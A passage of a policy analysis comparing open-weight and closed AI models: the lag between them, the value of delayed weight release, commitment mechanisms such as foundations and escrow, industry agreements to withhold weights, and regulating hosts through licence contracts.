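| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. This is a generous test, and the average gap rose from four months to six when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score.

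Mozilla's figure uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

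*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates on a single benchmark index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. Raschka found lags of 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so the gap has not steadily closed.

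All of these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, which outsiders can't test. And open models trail further in some skills, such as the cyber capabilities Barry measured in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

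### What delayed release would be worth

If OpenAI had promised to publish GPT-4's weights four years after the model's release in March 2023, users would get them in March 2027. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, scores 133 and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. Historians and researchers would welcome GPT-4's weights, but few businesses would have a use for them.

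A shorter delay would be worth more to users and cost the developer more. In the invented example below, a company has the best closed model, other developers' open models are four months behind, and the company's sales of its model halve every four months as newer models appear.

| Weights published after | Share of sales already made | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29% | 2 months ahead |
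| 4 months | 50% | Level |
| 6 months | 65% | 2 months behind |
| 12 months | 88% | 8 months behind |
| 4 years | Over 99.9% | 44 months behind |

The developer would keep some of its remaining sales after publication, because some customers would still buy access from it. But the example shows why copying the software terms would mean little. A delay gives users a better open model only if it is shorter than the gap, and by then the developer has made at most half its sales. Meta waited nine to fourteen weeks to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which is within that range. But Meta did not have the leading model, so its release still trailed two Chinese models.

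Releasing weights after a longer delay can still help people who have built a product on a closed model. If the developer withdraws the model or raises its price after a year, these people could run their own copy instead of rebuilding the product around another model. They would care more about having that particular model than about having the best one.

### What could bind a developer to stay open

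Elastic and Redis broke clear public promises with few legal consequences, so users have reason to want something stronger than an AI company's statement. Open-source projects have used three safeguards, some of which apply to models better than others.

One option is to give the project to a foundation, as happened with Valkey and OpenTofu. A foundation could hold a model's name and its published weights, but the company that pays for the next training run would own the result and could sell it under another name. The Linux Foundation looks after OpenMDW, which Lambert describes as a permissive licence covering weights, data and code together, and Nvidia has released a large Nemotron model under a version of it. The licence protects people who use that model, but it doesn't oblige Nvidia to release another. To secure future models, a foundation would need its own training budget or a contract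 entitling it to the company's later models.

A project can also deny its owner the right to relicense, as OpenTofu does. This works because the product still contains code written by outsiders. It would fail for a model trained by one company, because the model's next version would contain nobody else's weights.

Automatic later opening is more promising, because a company can set an opening date for each model at launch. The Business Source License does this for software, but there the public has the code from the start. With a closed model, nobody outside the company could publish the weights if it changed its mind, so the company would have to deposit them with an independent agent instructed to release them on that date. It could also promise customers refunds if it failed to deposit a later model. Without a penalty of this kind, the arrangement would cover only the models already deposited.

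A fixed date also creates a safety problem, because developers sometimes want to change a model before they publish it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release in early November, so Moonshot limited the model but still published its weights. An agent that had to publish the original weights could not allow for such changes. The contract could include a safety exception, but an outside evaluator would have to decide when it applied. Otherwise, the company could use it whenever publication became expensive.

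A law could apply directly to future models. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, but not those of internal or research models. He thinks this would slow AI development but require a real sacrifice from companies like Anthropic. It would stop a developer from going back on a promise of openness. But it would also prevent companies from selling a dangerous model behind filters, and give them a strong reason to keep their best models for internal use.

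### Inviting competitors as a commitment

Farrell and Gallini (1988) studied a commercial version of this problem in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*. In their model, a company is the only seller of a new product that customers must spend money to adopt. Once customers have spent it, the company can raise its price, and customers who foresee this may not adopt the product. The company can then do better by arranging in advance for competitors to supply the product later, because customers no longer have to trust its promises about price. Farrell and Gallini found that this helps when adoption costs are large, but that the company can typically earn as much without the commitment when those costs are small.

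For example, a product might be worth $100 a year to a customer for two years and cost $20 a year to supply. A supplier with no competitors would charge the full $100 in the second year. If rivals could supply the product by then, competition would bring the price down to $20, saving the customer $80 that year.

| Customer's setup cost | Highest first-year price with no later rivals | Highest first-year price with later rivals |
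|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $120 |
| $150 | −$50 | $30 |

With a setup cost of $60, the supplier makes a profit of $100 over the two years with or without rivals, but it gets the money later if it has none. With a setup cost of $150 and no rivals, it would have to pay the customer $50 to sign up. Few suppliers could do that safely, since people might take the money and never use the product. If the supplier invites rivals, it can charge $30 and make a $10 profit.

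Open weights can serve the same purpose. A business that builds on an open model knows that several hosts will compete to run it, and that it can run the model itself if they all charge too much. This may partly explain why a little-known developer like Moonshot gained from publishing its weights. The K3 licence weakens the commitment, since large hosts now need Moonshot's agreement, but small hosts and businesses that run the model internally can still avoid a high price.

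The argument fails for future models, because competitors can supply only the weights they already have. Suppose a company spends a year fitting its software, tests and staff training around Kimi models, and Moonshot then closes the next one. Hosts can keep offering the old model cheaply, but if the company needs the new one, Moonshot can charge it extra to avoid switching to another developer. The commitment lasts only as long as the old model is good enough, which may be only months. If customers can easily move to another developer's model, setup costs are small and the original developer gains little by committing itself.

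### Whether open developers would join an agreement

How easily developers can stop releasing model weights matters for proposals that they jointly limit what they release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, followed by coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing.

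The corporate retreats suggest that open developers may be less of an obstacle to such plans than they appear. Open developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model once they have published it, but many publish weights to win users, not out of principle. As their models become more valuable, they give up more revenue by publishing and will want to stop. A developer that already wants to charge has little to lose by agreeing not to publish, and it gains if the agreement also stops rivals from giving similar models away.

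Whether such an agreement would last depends on what a member could earn by leaving. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year when both publish and $3 billion when both stay closed. If one could earn only $2 billion by publishing alone, neither has a reason to leave. If it could earn $4 billion, because free weights would bring many customers to its cloud business, it will leave unless someone can penalise it. Moonshot, which depends on selling its models, is probably closer to the first case, and Alibaba and Amazon to the second. The more an agreement works by raising its members' revenue, the more it resembles a cartel, so developers would also need legal protection.

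The argument covers only the publication of weights. A company that closes its models to make money still wants to build better ones quickly and sell them widely, so closing them makes it no more willing to slow development.

Existing commitments have not tested any of this. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Meta among the signatories. Meta published Muse Spark Open about two weeks later, so the accord evidently did not stop its members from releasing weights.

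#### Closed developers may reopen

Elastic, Redis and Meta all reopened at least partly, each in a way that put little of its revenue at risk. An agreement to withhold weights would be under most strain when a member was losing users and could win them back by publishing. Allowing members to publish older models after a set delay would remove much of the temptation to leave. But the agreement would then restrict less, so members would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish at any age.

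#### Other developers may replace them

In the seven weeks after Meta published Muse Spark Open, Moonshot and Amazon both released stronger open models. Raschka's figures give a rough limit on how much one company's withdrawal could widen the gap between open and closed models. If Moonshot had never published K3.1 Pro, Ergo would still have been available on 3 December, 177 days behind the best closed models, so the gap would have been at most 84 days wider. If every American developer had stopped publishing instead, the gap would not have changed, because the leading open model is Chinese.

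An effective agreement would therefore have to include Chinese companies. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI if it leaves China permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Chinese developers also have a particular reason to refuse limits on open weights. If Moonshot closed its weights, it would lose some of the foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers, even if every rival closed theirs too.

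#### Released models remain

No agreement can remove weights that people have already downloaded. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can strip out a published model's safeguards, and some models now available can cause serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

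This objection is strong against attempts to undo existing risks but weaker against attempts to limit new ones. If nobody published anything better than K3.1 Pro, its lag would grow by a day every day, from 93 days to 458 by December 2027. Outsiders would improve it somewhat with further training and better tools, but defenders would still gain time to prepare for abilities that only closed models had.

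### How contracts with hosts help governments

Charging hosts may help regulators more than an agreement among developers would. Before Kimi K3, an American host could download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that courts might not let the government forbid this, because they could treat a download as an exempt transfer of information rather than a service or transaction.

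A host that needs Moonshot's agreement to sell K3 is clearly doing business with Moonshot, and Interconnected argues that this makes the arrangement easier to regulate. The US Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, which Interconnected says would apply far more plainly to a signed contract than to hosting without one. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host could not legally pay it a share of revenue.

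The same contracts could support milder rules. A government could require hosts that sign them to check who their largest customers are, filter dangerous requests or report misuse. Developers could also write such conditions themselves. Lambert reports that GLM-5.3's licence already requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold.

But this power reaches only some users. K3's terms exempt small hosts and most companies that run the model internally, and a criminal with enough hardware would run it without a contract. Hosts can also switch to permissively licensed models, which need no agreement. If the US government used Moonshot's contracts against it, Moonshot might drop the charge for American hosts and return to a licence that gave the government less to regulate. Other Chinese developers would have a reason never to introduce such a charge.

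US policy already treats open and closed models differently. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had considered banning open models and decided against it. In August Fortune (2026) reported on a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced closed model before release. Open-weight models appeared to be exempt, which some observers thought could help companies trying to catch up. Thirty days is about a third of the 93-day lead Raschka measured, so a mandatory scheme with the same exemption would give developers a noticeable reason to publish their weights.

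Control through hosts also works best while the strongest models are too large for most people to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. A government that regulates hosts can therefore influence who uses the newest open models, but that influence may fade within about a year, as equally capable models become small enough to run on consumer hardware.
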